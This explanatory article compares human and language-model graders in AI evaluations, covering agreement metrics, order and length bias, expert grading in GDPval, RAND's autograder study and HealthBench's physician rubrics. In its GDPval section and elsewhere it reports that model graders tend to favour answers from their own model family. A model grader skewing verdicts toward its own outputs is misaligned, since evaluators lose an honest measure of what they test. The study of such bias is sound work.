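# Human and language-model grading in AI evaluations: bias, circular scoring and disclosure

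## How answers from AI models are graded

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and turns its answers into scores. Some tasks can be scored mechanically, such as multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, and code, which either passes its tests or fails them. Essays, explanations, summaries and medical advice have no key, because many different answers can be good, so a grader has to read and judge each one. The grader may be a person (a human grader), another language model (a model grader, which many papers call an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder"), or a combination of the two. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has nine countries and the European Union as members. Its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as more and more central to how organisations measure what AI can do.

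### One question, three graders

Suppose evaluators test a model with the question "Why does ice float on water?" They have written a correct answer in advance, called the reference answer: "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands when it freezes." The evaluated model replies, "Water swells as it freezes, so a block of ice takes up more room than the same weight of liquid."

A simple program might search the reply for the words "less dense", find nothing and fail a good answer. It would pass "Ice floats because cold makes everything less dense", which is wrong, since most substances get denser as they cool. More sophisticated metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and short phrases an answer shares with the reference. These still compare wording, and Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation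 RAND, warn that such methods are cheap but brittle when an answer is phrased differently.

A human grader who remembers some school physics would pass the first reply and, after a moment's thought, fail the second. On harder questions, the grade depends a lot on who the grader is. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from Tufts University and a US Army research centre, recommends experts for judging clinical safety, because other people miss subtle and dangerous errors, and ordinary users for judging whether an answer was helpful to them. Experts are expensive, get tired and disagree with one another.

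A model grader works only with text. It receives instructions, the question and the reply, and writes a verdict from which a program extracts the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template, in which the grader must first write a step-by-step analysis and then give a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A capable grader would probably work out that the same weight in more space means lower density, and give the first reply a high mark. It should mark the second one down, but a weaker grader might accept that reply because it is short, confident and contains the right keyword. The grade is itself the output of a language model and can be wrong in the same ways as other such outputs.

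### What the grader sees and what it returns

In pointwise scoring, the grader rates one answer at a time, either on a scale or as pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* finds comparison especially useful when raters struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. But a comparison gives only a ranking, so if both explanations of floating ice are wrong, the grader still picks one as better. The order of the answers can also sway the verdict, and Dev and colleagues point out that evaluators do not always have a second answer to compare with.

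In either format, the grader may be given help, most directly a reference answer. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a reference answer gives the grader a target for correctness and discourages it from favoring length or irrelevant detail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends providing one for factual tasks where the grader may lack the knowledge to answer.

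A rubric is a written list of criteria or score levels. For the ice question, it might award a point for lower density, a point for expansion on freezing, and nothing to an answer that makes a false general claim. Depending on the rubric, the grader gives either one overall mark or a yes or no on each criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says the newer yes-or-no style has the advantage that the grader no longer has to calibrate a numerical scale. The advantage may not be large, since Dev and colleagues found no consistent gain from grading item by item rather than with a single prompt holding the whole rubric.

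With neither a reference nor a rubric, the grader has only a general instruction and its own knowledge, so a grader that doesn't know why ice floats can't catch a wrong explanation. A rubric alone may not be enough either. *SurveyEval* (2025), a test of machine-written literature surveys, gives its model grader a human-written survey on the same topic for scoring overall content, on the grounds that scoring from a rubric alone often becomes too lenient about argument and evidence. For the surveys' outlines, it uses written principles and no reference.

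### What "human in the loop" can mean

Evaluators often say that their grading has a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least four arrangements, and the human's job is quite different in each.

In the simplest method, humans grade everything. Two of the data sets that Dev and colleagues used were graded this way. Two or three experts scored each essay in a collection of school writing, and three biologists with doctorates scored each of 48 answers about biological techniques. The budget for experts limits how many scores can be collected this way.

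Human graders can also see a model's suggestion before they approve each score, which is presumably faster than grading without one. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* says that seeing model suggestions can change how raters behave, and it lists automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, among the known distortions of human judgement. A person's approval of a score therefore does not prove that they judged the answer independently.

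A model can also grade every answer while people regrade a random subset, called the human audit sample. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, at least two annotators labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third settled disputes. The model grader matched the resulting labels 92.67% of the time. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests systems where people and AI agents work together, a model grades only what a program cannot check directly from the state of the task. Under its audit plan, two reviewers label each sampled item using the same rubric as the model, and a third resolves disagreements.

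In an audit, people measure how far to trust the score but do not set it. Evaluators use this measurement in different ways. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which evaluators check that agreement between human and model ratings exceeds some threshold, then rely on the model's ratings alone. The paper proposes instead to treat the human ratings as the quantity of interest throughout and the model's ratings as cheap extra evidence about them.

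In the remaining arrangement, called escalation, a model grades the answers and passes doubtful cases to humans. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends this for high-volume monitoring, where nobody could read every output. It reserves scarce expert time for the doubtful cases, but humans never see the errors that the model makes with high confidence. Because the escalated cases are the hard ones, they also don't give a fair estimate of how often the model errs on the others. To estimate that, evaluators also need humans to grade a random sample.

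### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose humans and a model grader mark the same 100 answers. The humans judge 90 of them correct, and the model grader passes all 100. Its raw agreement with the humans is therefore 90%, a high score that it could have got without reading any of the answers.

Sensitivity and specificity can reveal that a grader passes every answer, whether good or bad. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If a grader passes all 100 answers in a set where 90 are good and 10 are bad, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) define the truth as what humans would judge, and assume that the humans agree or have some procedure for settling their disputes.

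Cohen's kappa compresses the comparison into one number, by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label. The humans label 90% of answers "correct" and the model grader labels 100% "correct", so by chance both would label 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of answers "correct" and 0.1 × 0 = 0% "incorrect". Chance agreement is therefore 90%. Observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

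A second invented grader, B, shows how much the raw figure can leave out. It passes 85 of the 90 good answers and fails 5 of the 10 bad ones.

| | Grader A (passes everything) | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed (sensitivity) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
| Bad answers failed (specificity) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Raw agreement with humans | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

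The two error rates also determine what score the evaluated model will appear to get. A grader passes some good answers and some bad ones, and the share it passes overall is the sum of the two:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For Grader A this gives 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 100%, and the result would be the same for any true rate. For Grader B it gives 0.944 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 90%, which matches the true rate only because the five good answers it rejects cancel the five bad ones it accepts. For a weaker model that is right half the time, Grader B's observed pass rate is 0.944 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 72%, so the 40-point difference between the two models appears as 18 points.

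An imperfect grader generally raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct a score for grader error by solving the equation for the true rate. This correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every evaluated model, and a grader that favours its own answers would break that assumption.

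Kappa can also mislead when the ratings vary little. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting the reasoning from court judgments, reports a rating scale on which two sets of scores matched exactly for 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category, so chance agreement was close to observed agreement and tiny differences in the ratings could change kappa a lot. A kappa near zero can therefore mean that the grader is useless or that the sample has too little variety to tell. Sensitivity and specificity help to separate the two cases if the sample has enough bad answers. With only 10 bad answers, Grader B's 5 out of 10 would be compatible with a long-run specificity anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

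A kappa of 1 is not always a sensible target for a model grader, because people don't agree perfectly with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used three human annotations for each of 1,994 items and found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of annotators. A model grader that scores 0.80 on those items agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

### Consistency, validity and reliability benchmarks

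A grader is consistent if it gives the same verdict every time it sees the same answer, as Grader A does. It is valid if its verdicts track the quality that the evaluator wants to measure.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a less extreme version of this in real systems. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 language models as graders. In the part of the study on consistency, they repeated each pairwise comparison three to five times and showed each pair of answers in both orders. A grader that ignored order would pick the first answer in half of its verdicts. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (a test-retest score of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but it missed the even split by 19 percentage points, so one position won about 69% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly repeatable and missed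 by 12.5 points. Re-running these graders would not have revealed the bias, because it is consistent from run to run. Most of the larger and newer models did much better, with Claude Opus 4.6 off by less than half a point, although GPT-5.4 still missed by 8.

Human graders can go wrong in the same way. If everyone on a panel always prefers the longer answer, their grades will agree closely but provide little evidence about which answers are correct.

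Psychologists and statisticians call this kind of consistency "reliability", but the same word also describes the AI systems under test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites the definition that the US standards institute NIST uses, which is roughly that a thing does what it should without failing, for a set time and under set conditions. A reliability benchmark tests how dependably a system is right. It may count factual errors, check whether a summary stays faithful to its sources, or run the same task repeatedly to see whether the result holds.

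Average accuracy does not show how reliable an AI agent is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (limits on how bad the failures get). To measure how consistent outcomes are, the paper takes the agent's success rate p on each task over several runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results over tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0 over many runs, although both have an average accuracy of 50%. An agent that succeeds on a task in 70% of runs scores 0.16 on that task.

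A grader has to decide whether each of those runs succeeded, so this kind of benchmark depends on its grader as much as any other benchmark does. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to check whether the agents broke any rules.

### Three positions on who should grade

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that qualified people should grade answers in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields, with models in supporting roles. Dev and colleagues argue that language models can take over much of the grading, because they cost far less and score about as accurately as nonexpert people on some tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes the middle view that a model may grade at scale if evaluators validate its verdicts against human judgement on a representative sample.

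## The case for human graders

Many benchmarks are meant to measure something that depends on people. A summary is useful if it helps its readers, and a sales presentation is good if a sales manager would be happy to show it to a client. An evaluator can ask the reader or the sales manager, and their answer is what the benchmark is meant to measure. A model grader's score is a prediction of that answer, which may be accurate, but evaluators can't know how accurate without asking people.

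Some of the bluntest versions of this argument come from researchers who test search engines, who have long relied on people to mark which documents are relevant to a query. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considers whether language models could do that work, and its primary concern is that "LLMs are not people". Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, write that "only humans can provide a gold standard for the evaluation of usefulness". In their view, a model that grades search results is doing the same job as a search engine, since both predict how relevant a passage is to a query, so its verdicts might be used to build a good search engine but can't establish whether one is good.

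Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on people's opinions, so the case for having humans grade correctness rests more on expertise and responsibility. A journalist who grades a chatbot's news summary, or a doctor who grades its medical advice, can explain the grade, defend it under questioning and lose some professional standing if it was careless. An expert who merely approves a model's suggested grade offers less assurance. A model grader can also produce an explanation, but only the evaluator who chose the model is responsible for it. This argument is about who should answer for mistakes and doesn't show that experts make fewer of them.

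### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024) gives a more technical argument in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He works at NIST, which sponsors the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search systems. For each search topic, the competing systems submit ranked lists of documents. The organisers pool the top documents from these lists, and the person who invented the topic marks each one as relevant or not. These relevance judgements become the answer key. A typical set takes about six contractors two to four weeks, which makes a language model an attractive substitute.

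Soboroff objects that a score against an answer key measures only how closely a system matches the key. Suppose a model writes the key for a topic and marks four documents as relevant, but misses a fifth that any human reader would want. A search system that returns exactly those four gets a perfect score. A better system returns all five, and the evaluator counts the fifth as a mistake. Because no system can score higher than the key and any improvement on it loses marks, Soboroff expects a new and better model to score below the older model that wrote the key.

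Soboroff accepts that a human answer key also sets a ceiling. But search engines are supposed to understand documents as well as people do, so a human ceiling at least matches the goal. A ceiling set by a model reflects only what that model could do when it wrote the key. Soboroff does allow a model to grade other systems if it has information they lack, for instance because its developers trained it on human judgements of the same topics. A model might also help catch human assessors' mistakes or produce rough labels for training.

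This argument is strongest for answer keys fixed in advance. A grader who reads each new answer may recognise a good one they could not have written, as an editor can recognise a good novel. The ceiling is then the best answer the grader can recognise. This limit also applies to human graders, and it may become a serious problem on tasks where models have overtaken most experts.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared human judgements from TREC's 2024 round with those of a model grader called UMBRELA, and concluded that the model could replace the people. The human and model rankings of 75 search systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. (Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders.) When Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the 20 best systems, it fell to 0.51, which means that the two rankings put about 24% of the pairs in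 opposite orders. Researchers who want to show progress have to compare good systems with one another, so agreement at the top matters most. However, people had judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz do not report how well two teams of human assessors would agree about the same 20 systems, which are presumably harder for people to rank too because they perform similarly.

### How professionals graded GDPval

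OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work expert grading can take. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response, such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or slides. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The experts who wrote them had at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

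OpenAI recruited additional experts to grade the models on 220 of the tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The grader ranked the pieces and wrote a detailed justification. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human professional's work, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The average comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model could take about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year.

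The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the style or content, because that would have changed the work being graded. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An attentive grader could sometimes have guessed which model produced a piece of work, or at least that it came from a model.

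The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between two experts who graded the same work averaged 70.8%. Two people flipping coins would average 50%, so the experts agreed only moderately.

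OpenAI also trained an experimental automatic grader, built on GPT-5, to imitate the experts' comparisons. Its agreement with them was 65.7%. The paper describes this as only 5% below the experts' agreement with each other, which is true, but if chance agreement is 50%, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' margin over chance. The real chance level is probably higher, since one side usually wins. Patwardhan and colleagues report no figure corrected for chance. They say kappa applies less directly to ordered scores such as theirs, although weighted kappa is designed for such scores.

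Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and usually loses. Human experts also find it harder to agree as the competitors get closer. That weakens the inference from Clarke and Dietz's figures for the top 20 search systems, because some of the drop might also have appeared with a second human team.

OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable because the automatic grader had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Its grades also agreed less with the experts' grades on work by capable OpenAI models, which the paper links to models' tendency to favour their own answers. OpenAI released the grader publicly but still recommends comparison by human experts, and says it does not consider the grader "a full substitute for industry expert graders".

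Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has since built its own version, GDPval-AA, which uses the tasks without the experts. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an early edition in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the outputs of two models at a time. The current edition, v2.1, uses a panel of judges on 220 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *GDPval-AA v2*, on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, dates the change to 15 June 2026 and describes the panel as three language models in rotation. A high score on GDPval-AA therefore means that other models preferred the work, whereas OpenAI's expert grading measured whether people in the occupation preferred it.

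### Cost and style

OpenAI's figures also show why evaluators want to avoid expert grading. A professional's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, which would cost $86 at median wages. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. Grading an answer therefore cost about a quarter as much as producing one by hand, and the evaluator has to pay again for each new model.

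This is a good reason to grade fewer answers, and perhaps to use a model for quick checks during development. But it doesn't change what a model's grade measures. If a benchmark is supposed to report what accountants think of a spreadsheet, a thousand model predictions may tell us less than a hundred accountants would. That depends on how accurate the predictions are, which we can only check by asking accountants.

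A second complaint is that presentation sways human graders too much, and GDPval offers some support for it. Claude Opus 4.1 won more often overall than GPT-5. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points after OpenAI prompted it to check its work rigorously, and in particular to convert its files to images and look for formatting errors.

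The graders may have been right to care about presentation, since a client would be poorly served by slides with text running off the edge. But it is a mistake to read "the experts preferred it" as "it was more accurate". Evaluators can reduce this confusion by asking graders about accuracy and presentation separately. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends defining the quality to be measured before choosing graders, and says that rubrics often improve consistency by replacing one overall impression with narrower judgements. Graders may still give polished answers too much credit for accuracy, but separate scores let evaluators look for this effect.

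### How many people should grade each answer

Critics of human grading can also point out that different people give different grades. One reply is that this need not matter for comparing systems. Soboroff cites a 1998 experiment by Ellen Voorhees, who found that people disagreed about which documents were relevant but that this barely changed the ranking of search systems. Supporters of model graders can use the same result to argue that if one careful person can replace another without changing the ranking much, perhaps a model can too.

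Another reply is to collect more ratings, but evaluators with a fixed budget must choose between rating more items and getting more ratings per item. If they can pay for 1,000 ratings, they could have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or 20 people rate each of 50 items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used a simulator to compare such plans.

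The simulator works on labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For each item, it draws a spread of opinion, say 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", from a distribution fitted to a real data set, and then samples human ratings from that spread. Model A's responses come from the same spread, so it imitates people perfectly. Model B's come from a mixture of that spread and random noise. Because Model A is better by construction, the researchers can check how many ratings a test needs to show it. They required p ≤ 0.05, which roughly means that a result this strong would appear at most one time in 20 if the models were equally good. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

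The best plan depends heavily on the metric. For accuracy, the evaluator takes the most common human label as the truth and counts how often the model's most common label matches it. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the share of people and the share of model responses choosing each label. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic. A model that says "toxic" 60% of the time and one that says it 95% of the time both match the majority, so their accuracy is the same. Total variation is 0 for the first model and 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 for the second.

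The table gives the smallest budget needed to detect the difference between the models when the noise made up 30% of Model B's mixture, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Data set | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (107,620 social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES (350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
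| D3code (4,554 items, rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| JobsQ1 (2,000 tweets about jobs, labelled by point of view) | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| JobsQ3 (the same tweets, labelled by change of job) | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google's research blog, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. They find that evaluators who care about the range of opinion often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if evaluators divide them well. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five data sets, and adding more made the test worse because it left money for fewer items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations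 via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice, but it had only three ratings per item and couldn't test large groups of raters.

For total variation, at 120 raters per comment, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments, and the best plan for JobsQ3 asks 240 people about a single tweet. This works in the simulator because every item comes from the same distribution. A real benchmark with eight comments would miss most of the ways a comment can be toxic. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical method. Pandita and colleagues found that, at the same budgets, the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item.

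The simulator also draws every rating independently, whereas in practice one strict person may rate hundreds of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) models how the same raters behave across items and finds that evaluators need more ratings in total. On one metric, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data. The figure of 1,000 ratings is therefore probably too low. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations by collecting new ratings, which they say their lab could not afford, and they studied short labels rather than grades for essays or professional work. The choice of metric probably matters for those grades too, but the exact numbers may differ.

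### What a split vote means

More raters give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but they don't explain why it divides. Suppose two accountants compare two spreadsheets, one clear but with a small arithmetic error, the other correct but almost unreadable. One accountant prefers the correct spreadsheet, and the other prefers the clear one because its error would take a minute to fix. Both have read carefully, but they disagree because the question "Which is better?" didn't tell them how to weigh accuracy against clarity. Hiring 50 more accountants would only show how accountants as a group weigh the two, while a more precise question might remove the disagreement.

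*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns against dismissing low agreement as noise, since it can also come from vague criteria, from asking about several qualities at once or from overloading the graders. A single grader's verdict may also be disputed by other experts. For GDPval, OpenAI took tasks on which a grader had preferred the human professional's work to GPT-5's, and asked other experts how serious the model's failure was. In about 23% of their ratings, these experts said GPT-5's work was better.

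*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes cases where the panel's preferences are the standard from cases where a correct label exists and the panel is the best available substitute for it. How an evaluator should treat a split vote depends on which case applies. In the first case, if 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, the split is the result. An evaluator who records the joke as "offensive" discards 40% of the answers and will mark a model as wrong for agreeing with them.

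When a question has a correct answer, a majority vote only estimates it and can be wrong. Adding graders helps only if each is more likely than not to be right. Suppose a medical question has a popular but mistaken answer, and each grader independently has a 40% chance of judging correctly. A majority of three graders will be right about 35% of the time, and a majority of nine only about 27%. For matters such as whether a drug is dangerous for a patient or whether a legal citation is accurate, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* therefore recommends treating substantial disagreement as a warning and bringing in more experts or checking an outside source.

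The same problem affects any test of a model grader against human labels. If five experts split three to two and the evaluator records only the majority verdict, a model that matches the two dissenting votes gets the same mark as one whose verdict no expert would accept. Keeping the individual votes lets the evaluator tell these cases apart.

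## The case for language models as graders

OpenAI's experts needed almost two hours to review one piece of work for GDPval, and few evaluators can pay for that. Without a model grader, evaluators would more often hire crowd workers or research assistants, or run a smaller test only once. Supporters of model grading compare it with these alternatives. A language model can grade a short essay for less than a cent, so evaluators can ask thousands of questions and test each new model as it comes out. It grades the last answer with the same instructions as the first and doesn't get tired. On some tasks it is also about as accurate as the people the evaluator would otherwise have hired.

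In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results, on health questions. They had 3,474 overviews to grade against 41,180 criteria written by physicians. At one minute per criterion, that would take about 690 hours, or four months of full-time work for someone with clinical expertise, which their own coders lacked. They used GPT-4.1 instead, and without it they would probably have had to run a much smaller study.

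### The early evidence from MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a model could stand in for human graders. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

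Zheng and colleagues found that when neither grader called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing. The researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict, so the 85% excludes those comparisons.

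A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgement. Suppose four out of five people would prefer answer A. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a grader that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Predicting the popular verdict is the right approach for a benchmark meant to measure what most people prefer, but it may give the wrong answer on one meant to measure correctness.

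Zheng and colleagues also reported two biases that still worry evaluators. To test for order bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked graders to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When graders were inconsistent, it was mostly because they favoured whichever answer came first. To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded copy before the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers, and GPT-4 preferred two.

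Evaluators can correct for order bias by grading every pair twice and counting a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. Newer graders need this correction less. Most of the larger models that Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested in 2026 showed little order bias, though GPT-5.4 still had some. Length bias is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better.

### RAND's comparison of grading methods

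The RAND study by Dev and colleagues gives more recent evidence, and its main practical advice is to keep the grader simple. They compared five ways of using a language model to score one answer at a time:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the instructions, the scoring scale, the question and the answer.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
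- **List of items:** the grader checks each item in the rubric in a separate call, gives it 0 or 1, and the scores are added up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights using artificial examples.
- **DSPy prompt optimisation:** software repeatedly adjusts the prompt to reduce the grader's error on artificial examples.

They tried these methods on four data sets that experts had already graded. These were 235 school essays from PERSUADE, 48 answers about biological techniques from BioTAQ, 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, and 70 TwistDNA logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. Three people had marked the HarmBench responses for whether the model complied. The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). Newer models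 have since overtaken all five.

The error measure is the average absolute difference between the grader's score and the experts' score, rescaled to make data sets with different scoring scales comparable. If the difference is divided by the range of the scale, an error of 0.134 on essays marked from 1 to 6 means the grader was off by about two-thirds of a point on average. The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1, with the comparison graders in the last two rows.

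| Grader | PERSUADE | BioTAQ | HarmBench | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.436 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | – | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | 0.235 | – |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.469 | 0.188 |
| Baseline model grader | 0.286 | – | 0.346 | 0.129 |
| Nonexpert humans | 0.159 | 0.187 | – | – |

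The single rubric did best or nearly best in every case, and the more elaborate methods sometimes did very badly. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted the artificial examples too closely and metaprompting sometimes added noise. Checking items separately seemed to help weaker graders. On BioTAQ, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but did not reduce GPT-4.1's.

The study's headline result is that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with other model graders. On HarmBench, error was 21 to 25 points lower, depending on the model, than with Prometheus, an older open-weight model trained specifically for grading. On TwistDNA, error was 9 points lower than with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. These results show that stronger models grade better than weaker ones, but they have no bearing on whether models can replace human graders.

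Dev and colleagues ran a small pilot with six people from a large research institution. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each after a short training session, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the administrative assistants', which was statistically significant. On biology, its error was 5.3 points lower than the research assistants' in a simple comparison, but the difference fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders.

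This is thin evidence for replacing human graders in general. The researchers calculated that the essay pilot was too small to reliably detect a difference of the size it found. One chapter says they discouraged the human graders from searching the web, but an appendix says they neither encouraged nor discouraged internet or AI tools, so a model may have helped with some of the human grades. A grader that outperforms someone who took one biology course may also still miss errors that a specialist would catch. Dev and colleagues recommend using model graders to replace or supplement nonexperts, and they ask benchmark developers to validate their graders against experts before using them.

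The cost result is much more certain. Grading 47 essays took each administrative assistant about five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in 10 seconds for about $0.19, less than 1/1,500 of the cost. At the rates Dev and colleagues assume for a crowd-work platform, about $16 an hour with fees, a person would cost about $80, still more than 400 times as much as the model. Even if the model's grades were somewhat worse than a crowd worker's, the model could still be the better purchase, since the savings could pay for many more questions or some expert grading.

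These ratios leave out the cost of checking whether the grader works, because they assume that expert grades already exist. An evaluator who has none must pay for some, but this cost is mostly fixed. Spending $5,000 on expert grades adds $5 per answer for 1,000 answers and five cents per answer for 100,000. Model grading is therefore most attractive for large benchmarks that evaluators run many times.

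### How HealthBench divides the work

Experts can also decide what a good answer must contain, and a model can then check each answer against their criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known medical example. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

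Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 judges whether the response meets each criterion. The response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible.

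Suppose a patient with a viral infection asks whether to take some leftover antibiotics, and a rubric gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics won't help, gives 5 for listing symptoms that need a doctor, and deducts 6 for advising the patient to take the pills. A reply that makes only the first point gets 7 out of 12, or 58%. Instead of judging how good the medical advice is overall, the grader answers three smaller questions, none of which requires much medical judgement. The physicians already supplied that judgement when they wrote the criteria, which evaluators can reuse for every new model. GDPval's experts, by contrast, have to grade each new model's work afresh.

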